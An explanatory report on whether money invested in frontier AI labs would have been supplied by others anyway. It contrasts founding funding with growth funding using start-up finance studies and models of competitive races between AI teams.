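# Money that creates an AI lab and money that enlarges one

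## What "someone else would have paid" means for new labs and for existing ones

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the US and Britain, and DeepSeek in China. Training such models takes thousands of specialised computers and sought-after researchers, and a new lab has to pay for both before it has customers. The money comes from wealthy founders, philanthropists, large technology companies and venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and accept that many of them will fail.

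Some of these funders think that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and critics have asked them why they help to build it. A common reply is that their money made no difference, because other investors would have paid. This is probably right for much of the money that goes into AI labs, but it is a weaker defense of money that creates a new frontier competitor. A new competitor trains its own models, and it can also change how much rivals spend, when they release their models and how much care they take. An extra dollar for a lab that investors already want to fund has much less effect on these things.

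### The replacement argument

The replacement argument, sometimes called the fungibility argument, is the claim that a funder's money made little difference because another funder would have supplied it. In its strongest form, the argument is that a dollar buys the same computers whoever sends it, and that good founders have more offers than they accept. If one investor declines, the founders take the next offer, hire the same people and train the same models, so the refusal changes who owns the shares but not what gets built. A worried funder may even do some good by taking the place of an indifferent one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care".

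The same reasoning appears in the ethics of careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate named Sophie who saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less able, who would have saved nine, so Sophie's difference is one life a week. MacAskill then applied the reasoning to harm. If Sophie declines a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, another engineer takes it, so her acceptance leaves people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with the other engineer. The replacement argument extends this reasoning to an investor deciding whether to fund an AI lab.

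People who study green and charitable investment call this test additionality. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025), in *Additionality*, give the example of a company that issues a bond to pay for wind turbines. If the company would have built the turbines anyway, the bond has no additional impact, whatever its buyers expected. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* defines an impact investor as one who seeks good outcomes that would not occur "but for" the investment. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018), in *How Investors Can (and Can’t) Create Social Value*, give a more exact test, under which an investment creates social value only if it gives the firm cheaper capital than ordinary commercial markets would, or causes the firm in some other way to do something different.

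*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp 2024) models this formally. An entrepreneur with little wealth can produce in a clean way or in a dirty way that earns more. Profit-seeking investors have ample capital and will back any project that repays them. A fund that cares about social costs then enters the market. If the fund looks only at the harm that its own companies do, it buys into firms that would have been clean anyway, the profit-seekers finance the dirty ones, and production is the same as without the fund. To change anything, the fund has to accept a financial loss by offering terms that a profit-seeker would not match. An investor who buys shares in a sought-after AI lab at the market price looks a lot like the fund that changes nothing.

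The model assumes abundant capital, but real founders have to find it. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, collected 148 financing offers that venture capital firms had made to 51 young technology companies. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable firm, and they sold such firms their shares at a discount of 10 to 14%, in effect paying for contacts, advice and a good name. They did so even though one company president whom Hsu quotes said, "The money is all the same." For the replacement argument, it matters more that Hsu studied only companies with more than one offer, because he needed to compare offers. His figures therefore cannot show how many start-ups had a single offer or none, and those are the start-ups for which a refusal would have made a difference.

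Famous refusals have the same defect as evidence, because a start-up that one investor declined and nobody else funded never became famous. About the best anecdotes for the view that someone else will pay are in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), which recounts that the venture firm Bessemer turned down chances to invest in Google, Intel, Apple, FedEx, eBay and PayPal. All of them found other backers. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and held a stake worth $4 billion when it sold.

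Even in career ethics, where the argument fits best, some of its early promoters have come to give it less weight. It was a key idea for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, but the organisation's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often has no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. Funders can be similarly scarce if few people with money believe in what a founder proposes.

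### Existence funding and scale funding

Existence funding is money without which a lab would not start, would start much later, or would close before reaching the frontier. Scale funding is money that changes how large or how fast an already viable lab is, but not whether it exists. In both definitions, "money" means the sum, regardless of who supplies it. Whether another funder would have supplied that sum is a separate question.

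Whether money is existence funding or scale funding depends on its effect, not on the date of the round. A first cheque is scale funding if the lab's founder could comfortably have paid for everything, and a rescue in a lab's fifth year can be existence funding.

Economists make a similar distinction between the extensive margin, which concerns whether a firm exists or enters a market, and the intensive margin, which concerns how much an existing firm does. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf apply this distinction to innovation. They place research spending by listed companies on the intensive margin, while the choice of which young firms to fund bears on the extensive margin. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a paper on investors who shift their portfolios towards sustainable companies, uses the terms differently. Its "extensive margin" refers to helping companies that are already sustainable grow faster,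 which this report calls scale funding. The paper also cites recent evidence that casts doubt on whether investors can do much for such companies by lowering their cost of capital. This evidence favours the replacement argument, at least for established firms.

The replacement argument is most convincing for purchases of listed shares. A participant in the online discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* (an ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange) argued that people who worry about AI need not avoid AI companies' shares, because they would have a "pretty negligible" effect on those companies' capital. That seems right, because someone who buys a listed share normally pays its previous owner, and the company receives nothing.

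Money that goes to the company itself can matter more, even when the company is in no danger. In Oehmke and Opp's model, when a firm cannot raise as much as it could usefully spend, a socially minded fund can do the most good by enabling it to produce more in the clean way than profit-seekers would finance. Scale funding is thus easy to replace only where finance is plentiful. The clearest case is a hot market, a period in which investors offer sought-after companies more money than they choose to take, so a lab that loses one investor can turn to another.

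A new lab with an odd plan and no record is in a different position, and its chances depend a good deal on the year. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2004. Those that started when investment was high went bankrupt more often, but the ones that succeeded were valued more highly when they went public and filed more patents, which were cited more often. Investors seem to back riskier and more novel companies when money is plentiful.

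To check whether there were simply more novel ideas at such times, the two economists used the money flowing into buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Large institutions tend to put money into buyout and venture funds together, so a surge in buyout money brings a surge in venture money that has little to do with new technology. The pattern still held. The study is about start-ups in general and its youngest companies date from 2004, so it gives no replacement probability for any AI lab. It does suggest that an unusual lab that would easily find a second backer in a boom might not find one in a quiet year.

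In the 2010s, labs that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, may have had few other investors to turn to. One contributor to the forum discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* remembers AGI research in that decade as a tolerated fringe topic that would not have drawn much interest from investors. The discussion includes no count of investors to support this impression. If the impression is accurate, early money for AGI was harder to replace than the same money would be now.

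### How large the difference is

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

**expected effect = (1 − replacement probability) × (the lab's own contribution + rivals' response − what its staff and computers would have done elsewhere)**

The replacement probability is the chance that, if this funder had declined, equivalent money would have arrived on similar terms and at about the same time. Everything else is best measured in time. An AI timeline is the expected date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, and the expected effect of the funder's money is the number of days by which it brings that date forward.

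The lab's own contribution is the progress that comes directly from its work. Rivals' response is the change in rivals' spending, release dates or caution that a new competitor causes. This effect can be large or small and could even be negative, and theorists of competitive races disagree about when to expect each. For scale funding it is usually close to zero, since rivals have already reacted to the lab.

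The last term is there because a new lab's researchers would otherwise have worked somewhere else, quite possibly at a competitor, and someone else would have used its computers. Working out how much to subtract is hard. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised what he called the Simple Analysis of replacement, which compares a person only with the one who would have taken the job instead. That second person would have left another job, which a third person would have filled, and so on. When a researcher leaves an old lab for a new one, the old lab hires a replacement, so it loses less than the new lab gains.

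Money also has a chain of this kind, which the formula leaves out. An investor who loses a place in one lab's funding round still has money to invest. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right that extra capital pushes venture investors towards more novel companies, some of that money may go to the next new lab. A funder who wants to crowd out careless investors should at least consider where they will invest instead.

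All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new lab would bring some capability forward by 90 days through its own work, and by another 60 days because rivals would speed up in response. Its staff and computers would have brought the capability forward by 30 days if they had been used elsewhere. Subtracting those leaves 120 days, or about 4 months. The same kind of calculation for a growth cheque to an existing lab gives 5 days.

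| Cheque (invented figures) | Replacement probability | Speed-up if nobody else would have paid | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding cheque | 90% | 120 days | 12 days |
| Growth cheque | 90% | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Founding cheque | 99% | 120 days | 1.2 days |

At the same replacement probability, the founding cheque has 24 times the effect of the growth cheque. If the founding cheque's replacement probability rises to 99%, its effect falls to little more than a day. At about 99.6%, its effect is the same as the growth cheque's at 90%.

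The distinction between the two kinds of funding weakens the replacement argument without refuting it. A founding investor who can be 99% sure that others stood ready to fund the lab has a decent defence. But hardly anyone can tell 90% from 99% here, because both count as "very likely" and nobody can rerun a lab's founding a hundred times. Yet the investment's expected effect is ten times larger at 90% than at 99%. For funding that enlarges an existing lab, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the expected effect is small either way.

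Multiplying 10% by the contribution of a lab that went on to succeed may also give too high a figure. The 120 days should describe the lab as it would be in the cases where nobody else was willing to pay, and in many of those cases other investors will have stayed away because the lab looked weak. The size of the error depends on how well investors judge unproven companies. Bessemer's record is not encouraging, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that venture investors can judge a company's risk better than its quality, so a lab that everyone else turned down could still turn out to be important.

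The formula gives the size of a speed-up but not whether it is good or bad. Someone who thinks researchers need more time to make AI safe would see a 12-day speed-up as a harm, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases would see it as a benefit. Both views appear in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). The post quotes a comment from the forum LessWrong, whose writer believed that communities concerned with AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had thereby had a large effect on timelines, and might have done better not to help found any of them. The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, called the comments insightful but said he would give them "a different valence".

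### Late money, groups of investors and the rising price of the frontier

People who say that someone else would have paid seldom say when. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new lab had a 60% chance of finding other money promptly, a 30% chance of finding it a year late, and a 10% chance of never finding it, and that a year's delay would lose 40 of the 120 days. A funder who ignores dates will put the replacement probability at 90% and the expected effect at 12 days. But late money replaces only part of what the funder's money would achieve, so the probability of full replacement is 60%. The expected effect is 30% of 40 days plus 10% of 120 days, which comes to 24 days, twice the first answer. The effect of a delay is also hard to guess. A founding team that waits a year may take other jobs, in which case late money achieves little more than no money. Or the team may start late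 and catch up quickly by copying what others have published, in which case the delay matters little.

Another difficulty is that when several investors fund a lab together, their individual effects do not add up to the effect of the group. Suppose a lab needs five investors and six are willing. Any one of the six could have refused without changing anything, but if all six had refused, there would have been no lab, so the group is responsible for the 120 days. Showing that each investor was replaceable therefore does not show that the group was. If only five had been willing, any one refusal would have stopped the lab, so each investor is responsible for the full 120 days, and the five shares add up to 600.

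Which figure matters depends on who is deciding. One investor acting alone can reasonably use the effect of one refusal. A foundation that advises many donors, or a community forming a shared attitude to AI labs, is choosing for a group and should use the effect of the whole group refusing. Investors often fall somewhere in between. If they share advisers and read the same arguments, they will tend to decline together, and replacement money has to come from outside their circle. Hsu points out that early investors can strongly influence who invests later, through referrals and reputation. When a respected first investor declines, others may take it as a warning, which makes that investor harder to replace than one who joins when the round is nearly full.

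The same problem arises for investors who want to displace indifferent ones. Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, study how investors compete to own socially valuable assets. If a place in a lab's funding round would otherwise have gone to another investor with the same worries about AI, taking it displaces that investor instead of an indifferent one.

The last complication is that staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive, because each generation of models has tended to need more computing power than the one before. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million in a lab's first year and the price triples every year (these figures are invented too). A lab that has raised $500 million can pay for the first model and the second, which costs $300 million. The third costs $900 million, and the lab has $100 million left. It might survive as a company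 by selling what it already has, but its rivals would no longer need to keep pace with it, much as if it had closed. The round that pays for the third model may be the lab's fourth or fifth, but it is existence funding in the sense that it still determines whether the frontier has one competitor more or one fewer.

Such a round can be easier or harder to replace than the first. It can be easier because investors by then have products and revenue to judge, while the first backers had only a team and a plan. It can be harder because far fewer people and firms can put up several billion dollars than a few million. A leading lab in a hot market will usually find the money, but one that has fallen a generation behind may depend on the one or two companies that can afford to invest and see a reason to.

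## Studies of early and late start-up funding

Economists have studied ordinary start-ups in cases where something like chance decided which of two similar firms got the money. This comes closer to rerunning a firm's founding, which nobody can do for an AI lab. They found that early money changed the course of many young firms. For larger and better-connected firms, the evidence more often favours the replacement argument.

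### A small grant and a large one

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studies grants that the US Department of Energy makes to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. A first-phase grant of about $150,000 pays for roughly nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Firms that win one can apply for a second-phase grant of $1 million for larger tests. The government takes no shares in return.

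Comparing all the winners with all the losers would prove little, because officials try to pick the better firms. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the working paper that preceded the article, Howell explains how she dealt with this. The department runs competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination, and each attracts about ten applicants. Three outside experts review every application, and officials who work on that technology then rank the applicants. A separate office decides how many grants to make in each competition, and the average is 1.7. The officials do not know how many grants there will be when they rank the firms, so they cannot place a favourite just above the cutoff. If the office settles on two grants, the second-ranked firm wins and the third-ranked firm loses, although a slightly larger budget would have paid for both.

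Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the cutoff was set independently of the ranking, the two groups should be similar apart from the grant. They did look alike beforehand, as 9% of the lowest-ranked winners and 8% of the highest-ranked losers had already raised venture capital, according to the appendix to Howell's *Financing Innovation*.

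In the working paper, a first-phase grant raises a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. In the published article, the chance "approximately" doubles, and several estimates in the appendix put the gain at about 10 percentage points. Winners were also more likely to earn revenue (63% against 52%) and filed more patents, though the size of the patent effect depends a good deal on the statistical method.

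The venture capital figures imply that, of every 100 winners, roughly 10 would have raised venture capital anyway, 9 raised it because of the grant, and 81 never raised any. This assumes that the grant did not discourage any firm from raising venture capital. Nearly half of the 19 firms that raised it would therefore be wrong to conclude from investors' interest that they had never needed the grant. A lab's later popularity with investors is similarly poor evidence that its first money was easy to replace.

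The grants did most for firms that probably had trouble finding money. The gain was 17 points for firms less than three years old and under 5 for those ten years or older. It was 18 points in young technologies such as solar and wind, against 7 in established ones such as coal and gas. The gain was also larger when venture investors were making fewer deals, although Howell cautions that other economic conditions could explain this. Contrary to this pattern, the grants had more effect in cities with a lot of venture capital, especially around San Francisco, even though money should have been easier to find there. Perhaps a working prototype helps most when investors are nearby to see it.

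Howell also asked whether the firms had benefited from the money or from the government's approval. Approval should sway a sensible investor only if the officials' rankings predict which firms do well, and she found that the rankings did not. She concluded that firms spent the money on building and testing prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Seattle, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the work the grant paid for had helped.

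This is a problem for the replacement argument. Oscilla's venture investors invested in November, after seeing results that the government's grant had paid for, so their investment doesn't prove that other money was available in May. If the government had declined, they might have declined too. A funder who claims that a lab's second-round investors would have funded its first round has to explain why they would have invested before there were any results.

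The second-phase grant, almost seven times as large, had no measurable effect on later venture capital and only a small one on patents. This is weaker support for scale funding than it first appears, because the firms that investors liked best had often left before the second-phase competition began. In the working paper, 37% of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase. Of these, 19% had raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 9% of the firms that applied and lost and 8% of those that applied and won. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell says firms did not apply partly because the rules excluded those that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Firms also told her that the paperwork was not worth the trouble once they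 had private money.

The comparison therefore covers only the firms that stayed, and it cannot show what $1 million would have done for the others. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as 12 points, which would be more than the first-phase grant achieved, though much less per dollar.

The firms that left passed up a chance to get $1 million from the government without having to give up any shares, in many cases because they already had investors whose money could replace it.

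Neither grant corresponds exactly to existence funding or scale funding. The median applicant was six years old, and fewer than a quarter of the firms had gone out of business by 2014, so most could evidently survive without a first-phase grant. The grant often determined whether a firm went on to raise the kind of money that pays for rapid growth. A lab that failed to raise that money would never reach the frontier.

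Howell's clearest evidence for the replacement argument comes from firms that win many grants. She reports in the NBER summary that grants to larger firms with many awards seem to crowd out private investment, replacing money the firms would have raised elsewhere. The appendix to *Financing Innovation* similarly reports that the effect of a first-phase grant on venture capital shrinks by about 4 points for every 100 awards a firm has already won from other agencies, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

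More recent research supports the idea that a grant's effect depends heavily on who receives it. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on its aircraft. In open ones, firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2022), winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later venture capital by 5.4 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average chance among open applicants. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. The open competitions attracted more start-ups that were new to defence work, but this explains only part of the difference, because open awards also had a larger effect on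 firms that had entered both kinds. In Europe, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The causal effects of R&D grants*, used a cutoff like Howell's and also found that grants to small firms increased innovation.

### Can other investors supply the same thing?

Governments are unusual funders, so studies of private ones are also useful. Angel investors are wealthy people who put their own money into young companies, often in groups that listen to founders' pitches together. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2010) uses the records of two such groups. The larger, Tech Coast Angels in southern California, recorded how many members expressed interest in each proposal. No members were interested in 64% of the more than 2,500 ventures in its database. The group funded 17% of the ventures that interested 15 to 19 members but 38% of those that interested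 20 to 24. The economists treated this jump as a cutoff and compared ventures somewhat below it with ventures somewhat above.

The ventures above the cutoff were more likely to survive for at least four years, and traffic to their websites grew faster. They were no more likely to raise further money from outside the group. The result was the same in the version that Kerr and colleagues published in 2014. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* suggests in its abstract that money may not be "a central input of angel groups". Angels also give advice and introduce founders to business partners.

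If that is right, the replacement argument can hold for an investor's money but not for the investor's other contributions. Ventures just below the cutoff could raise outside money about as easily as the others, yet they did worse. This fits Hsu's finding that founders accept a lower price for their shares from investors with good reputations. A founding backer who recruits researchers for a lab, or arranges for it to use someone's computers, contributes something that another investor might not.

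The angel study is less convincing than Howell's because the economists found the cutoff in the data, and no separate office had set it. Members who liked a venture may have drawn in other members, so the ventures above the cutoff could have been a little better from the start. But the economists found that the ventures on either side looked similar when they first approached the group.

Money that replaces lost funding may come with different conditions. In the NBER summary, Howell describes a study in which she and four other economists followed people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities. When federal funding in a researcher's field fell sharply, private companies made up part of the loss. The researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, but their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by nearly half. Companies often want to own the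 results of research they fund, whereas federal grants usually leave researchers free to do what they like with them.

Tax credits for angel investors are a better case for the replacement argument. Most American states offer them, and Howell and her co-authors found that the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18% but produced no detectable increase in new high-tech firms or in jobs. Company insiders and founders' relatives often claimed the credit for investments they would have made anyway. Professional investors, who make most of their money from a few very large successes, paid little attention to it.

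Whether a lab that everyone else turned down would have been weak anyway depends on how well funders can tell strong applicants from weak ones. Bessemer's record was poor, and government officials do not seem to be very good at it either. The Energy Department's rankings did not predict success. Gowder describes a study of health-care grants from the National Institutes of Health, which used economic stimulus money to fund 19 extra applicants in 2009. On most measures, the 479 firms it had chosen first did only as well as these 19 or slightly better, though 19 firms are too few to settle much. The angels seem to have judged somewhat better, since the apparent benefit of their backing shrank by a quarter when Kerr and colleagues looked only at ventures near the cutoff. Most of the benefit remained, however, even for ventures that the group came close to refusing.

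### What a flood of money changes

Tax credits mostly rewarded people who would have invested anyway. When institutions put a lot of money into venture funds, the funds seem to choose differently. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found a strong pattern in which start-ups funded in hot markets failed more often but had bigger successes. They ranked the quarters from 1985 to 2004 by the number of start-ups that received their first funding. Moving from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a busy one (the 75th) raised a start-up's chance of going bankrupt from 20% to 35%. For a company that eventually went public, the same move added about $54 million to its value on the first day of trading.

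One possible explanation for this pattern is that careless investors rush in during a boom while experienced ones pick the best companies. To test this, the researchers compared each investor's choices in busy quarters with the same investor's choices in quiet ones. The pattern remained, so investors were changing what they bought. The most experienced investors accounted for the larger successes. Less experienced investors also had more failures in hot markets, but without clearly bigger successes to make up for them.

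Leaving out start-ups first funded during the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000 cuts the estimated link between a busy market and bankruptcy by more than half, but does not eliminate it. The link between a busy market and higher values for successful companies hardly changes.

*Financing Risk and Innovation*, by the same economists (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017), offers an explanation. Investors usually fund a start-up in stages so that they can stop if the early results are bad. But a start-up that needs several rounds is worth backing only if someone will fund the later ones. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the theory.

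A project needs $10 million. It has a 20% chance of paying back $40 million, a 30% chance of failing outright and a 50% chance of an unclear result. After an unclear result, another $10 million buys a 60% chance of the $40 million. If investors are confident that someone will provide the second sum, they expect an average gain of $5 million. If they are sure that nobody will, they expect an average loss of $2 million, and they all decline. One investor could promise the full $20 million at the start, but would then pay for a second attempt even when the first had clearly succeeded or failed, and would only break even on average.

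In the economists' model, there are always enough investors to pay for every worthwhile project. A good start-up can still go unfunded because each investor expects the others not to invest next time. Very novel start-ups are most at risk, since the option to stop funding is worth most when the outcome is most uncertain. A funder therefore cannot show that money was replaceable just by showing that investors had plenty of it, because those investors also had to expect each other to keep investing.

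A boom therefore makes any single founding cheque easier to replace, but founding money still matters in aggregate, because some of the novel firms funded in a boom would have struggled to start in a quiet year. This evidence is limited, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf inferred the change from the kinds of start-ups that investors backed and could not see what happened to the founders whom investors refused.

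In a downturn, investors may drop companies for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, review research showing that venture firms with heavy losses in information technology after the dot-com crash were more likely to stop funding their biotechnology companies. Other work in the review suggests that in downturns investors either favour start-ups that can soon cover their own costs or reserve money for companies they already own. A lab that expects to spend heavily for years before it earns much would be badly placed in such a market.

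Established companies can also raise money easily while new ones struggle to. Janeway and colleagues describe a study by Bernstein and others of the period after 2014, when private companies began raising very large late rounds. The industries that received the most late-stage money had the sharpest falls in the number of start-ups getting early funding. The suggested reason is that a small number of people control most of the late-stage money and prefer to make a few huge investments, so early investors crowd into the start-ups most likely to receive one. The enormous recent rounds of leading AI companies therefore don't prove that a new lab could easily have found another backer.

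### From small firms to frontier labs

These studies are hard to apply to AI labs because they involve much smaller sums. The start-ups in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample raised an average of $5.5 million in their first round, and those that went public had raised an average of $44 million by then. The grants are smaller still. Even today, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026), the legal limits are $305,000 for the first phase and $2 million for the second. A lab that needs $1 billion needs the equivalent of more than 6,000 of the Energy Department's $150,000 first-phase grants.

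It is unclear whether early money matters more or less to a frontier AI lab than to the firms Howell studied. Few investors can provide $1 billion, but the lab's founders are often well-known researchers who, unlike an unknown energy firm, don't need a grant to get noticed. Howell's method measures the effect of a grant on firms close to the cutoff, and a team that well known is far from it.

Prototypes may also be less informative in AI. A wave-energy company could test an important part of its design for $150,000. A new lab can train a small model cheaply, but investors may learn little from it about whether the lab could build one of the best models in the world. If they have to pay for a large model to find out, the first backer takes a much bigger risk, and fewer others may be available to replace that backer.

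A more basic problem is that these studies measure what happened to the firms that got the money, such as whether they survived, filed patents or raised more, but not how competitors reacted. Howell came closest, because she checked whether the winners had taken venture capital away from the losers. Venture investors tend to invest near their offices, so any such effect should be strongest when winners and losers come from the same city. The grant's effect was slightly larger in those cases, at 11.9 points against 9.9, but a difference that small could easily be chance. She could not test whether firms that had never applied lost out, or whether total investment in clean energy changed.

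Even this check covers only who got the venture capital, not whether the losers worked faster or took more risks because a competitor had won. The method would have trouble detecting that, because it uses the losers to estimate what would have happened to the winners without a grant. It works only if a grant to one firm has little effect on the others. That is a fair assumption for most small energy companies, but not for a handful of labs that watch each other closely. If a new lab caused all its rivals to release their models six months early, and released its own at the same time, a comparison between the new lab and its rivals would find no effect.

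## Models of a race that gains one more competitor

Howell's method could not have detected a new lab's effect on its rivals. Economists have tried to work out that effect with models in which they add a competitor to a race and calculate what the others would do. The results depend on the assumptions, and for a new AI lab the most important assumption is where its people and computers come from.

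### The wait for the first success

Patent-race models describe firms that compete to make the same invention. In the simplest kind, each of n labs succeeds at rate h a year, which means that its chance of success in any short period is the same however long it has been trying. The average wait until one of them succeeds is:

**expected wait = 1 / (n × h)**

Two labs with a rate of 0.1 per year each have a combined rate of 0.2, so the expected wait is 5 years. The table uses invented rates to show what could happen when a third lab enters.

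| Situation | Rate of each lab | Combined rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| A third lab brings new people and computers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| A third lab only divides the existing people and computers | 0.067 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| A third lab divides them, and rivalry makes all three work harder | 0.08 | 0.24 | 4.2 years |

A third lab whose people and computers would not otherwise have worked on AI brings the invention forward by 20 months. If all its people and computers come from the other two labs, its contribution only makes up for what they lose, and the wait is still 5 years. Any speed-up then has to come from a change in behaviour. In the last row, rivalry lifts each lab's rate from 0.067 to 0.08, and the invention comes 10 months sooner even though the industry has no more people or computers.

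The time a new lab saves also depends on how many labs already exist. If each new lab brings new resources, the second lab in this example saves 5 years, the third saves 20 months and the fourth saves 10 months. Other things being equal, money that created a lab when only one or two others existed sped things up more than money that creates one when there are already many.

Dividing the same resources among three labs leaves the wait at 5 years only if a lab with two-thirds of the resources succeeds at two-thirds of the rate. If the rate instead rises with the square root of resources, so that a lab needs four times as much to double its rate, each of the three smaller labs has a rate of 0.082 and the wait falls to 4.1 years. But a lab may need a great deal of computing power to have much chance at all. If the three smaller labs each had a rate of only 0.05, adding the third lab would delay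 the invention by 20 months. The rising cost of frontier models makes this a real possibility.

### Whether rivals invest more or less

The table's last row is based on the assumption that rivalry makes labs work harder. Two early models of patent races give opposite results on this. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that each firm invests less when another joins the race. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated his model and found that each firm invests more.

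Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model give different results because they make different assumptions about when firms pay for research. In Loury's model, each firm pays once, at the start, and a larger payment buys a higher rate of success for as long as the race lasts. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay every year until one of them wins.

Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion and a lab could raise its rate from 0.1 to 0.15. Against one rival with a rate of 0.1, this would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a gain worth $1 billion. Against two such rivals, its chance would rise from 33.3% to 42.9%, a gain worth about $950 million. A lab that has to pay for the improvement in advance will therefore pay slightly less when it has more rivals.

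Now suppose that the lab pays by the year. With the improvement, the race lasts 4 years on average against one rival but only 2.9 years against two. The lab could afford up to $250 million a year in the shorter field and about $333 million a year in the more crowded one, because it expects to stop paying sooner. (These figures ignore interest and the cost of the lab's existing research.)

Both models nevertheless imply that an extra firm makes the invention arrive sooner. In Loury's model, firms cut back when another joins, but not by enough to cancel out the newcomer's research. Two labs with rates of 0.1 a year have an expected wait of 5 years. If a third lab joined and the first two slowed down, so that all three had rates of 0.09, the expected wait would fall to 3.7 years. If all three had rates of 0.11 instead, it would fall to 3 years.

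AI labs spend money in both ways. A lab that builds a data centre commits much of the money in advance, as in Loury's model, though it can still use the computers to serve customers if a rival wins the race. Salaries and short-term computer rental are closer to the yearly payments in Lee and Wilde's model. The two models therefore don't settle whether existing labs will spend more when a new one enters. Both also assume that the newcomer brings its own resources. If it has to take people and computers from the other labs, Loury's result gives less reason to hope that a new lab will speed up research, and Lee and Wilde's result becomes more important.

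### Teams that trade safety for speed

These models treat the invention as a prize with no dangers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) instead considers teams that can go faster by being less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that model and gives its solution for teams that know one another's capabilities.

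Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Another number, enmity, measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival. At an enmity of 0.4, losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is equally bad.

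The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety below 0.1. Winning with a 10% chance of avoiding disaster is worth 0.1 to the second team, and so is losing to a leader with a 20% chance, because at this level of enmity a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as its own. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

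An extra team raises the average risk because, with more teams, the best two tend to be closer together. When μ is smaller than enmity, the risk of disaster is:

**risk = 1 − μ / (enmity × (n + 1))**

When μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the risk is 83% with two teams and 87.5% with three. When μ is 2, so that capability counts for more, the corresponding risks under Bova and colleagues' fuller formula are 42% and 53%.

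These are averages over many possible newcomers. A newcomer that ranks third or lower doesn't change the risk, because the leader considers only the team immediately behind it. One that takes a large lead can reduce the risk. On this model, funding a lab that never gets close to the front would do no harm to safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c / (1 + enmity × (n − 1)), again up to 1. An extra team makes every existing team less careful, but it also raises the chance that the winner will be very capable, and more capable teams choose higher safety levels. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, a third team raises the risk from 56% to 62.5%. With μ at 4, it lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. So an extra team can make the race safer if rivals know little about each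 other and capability matters much more than skimping on safety.

The terms on which labs compete also matter. Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings if it wins. This reduces enmity by narrowing the difference between winning and losing. In the formula above, cutting enmity by a quarter exactly offsets the arrival of a third team.

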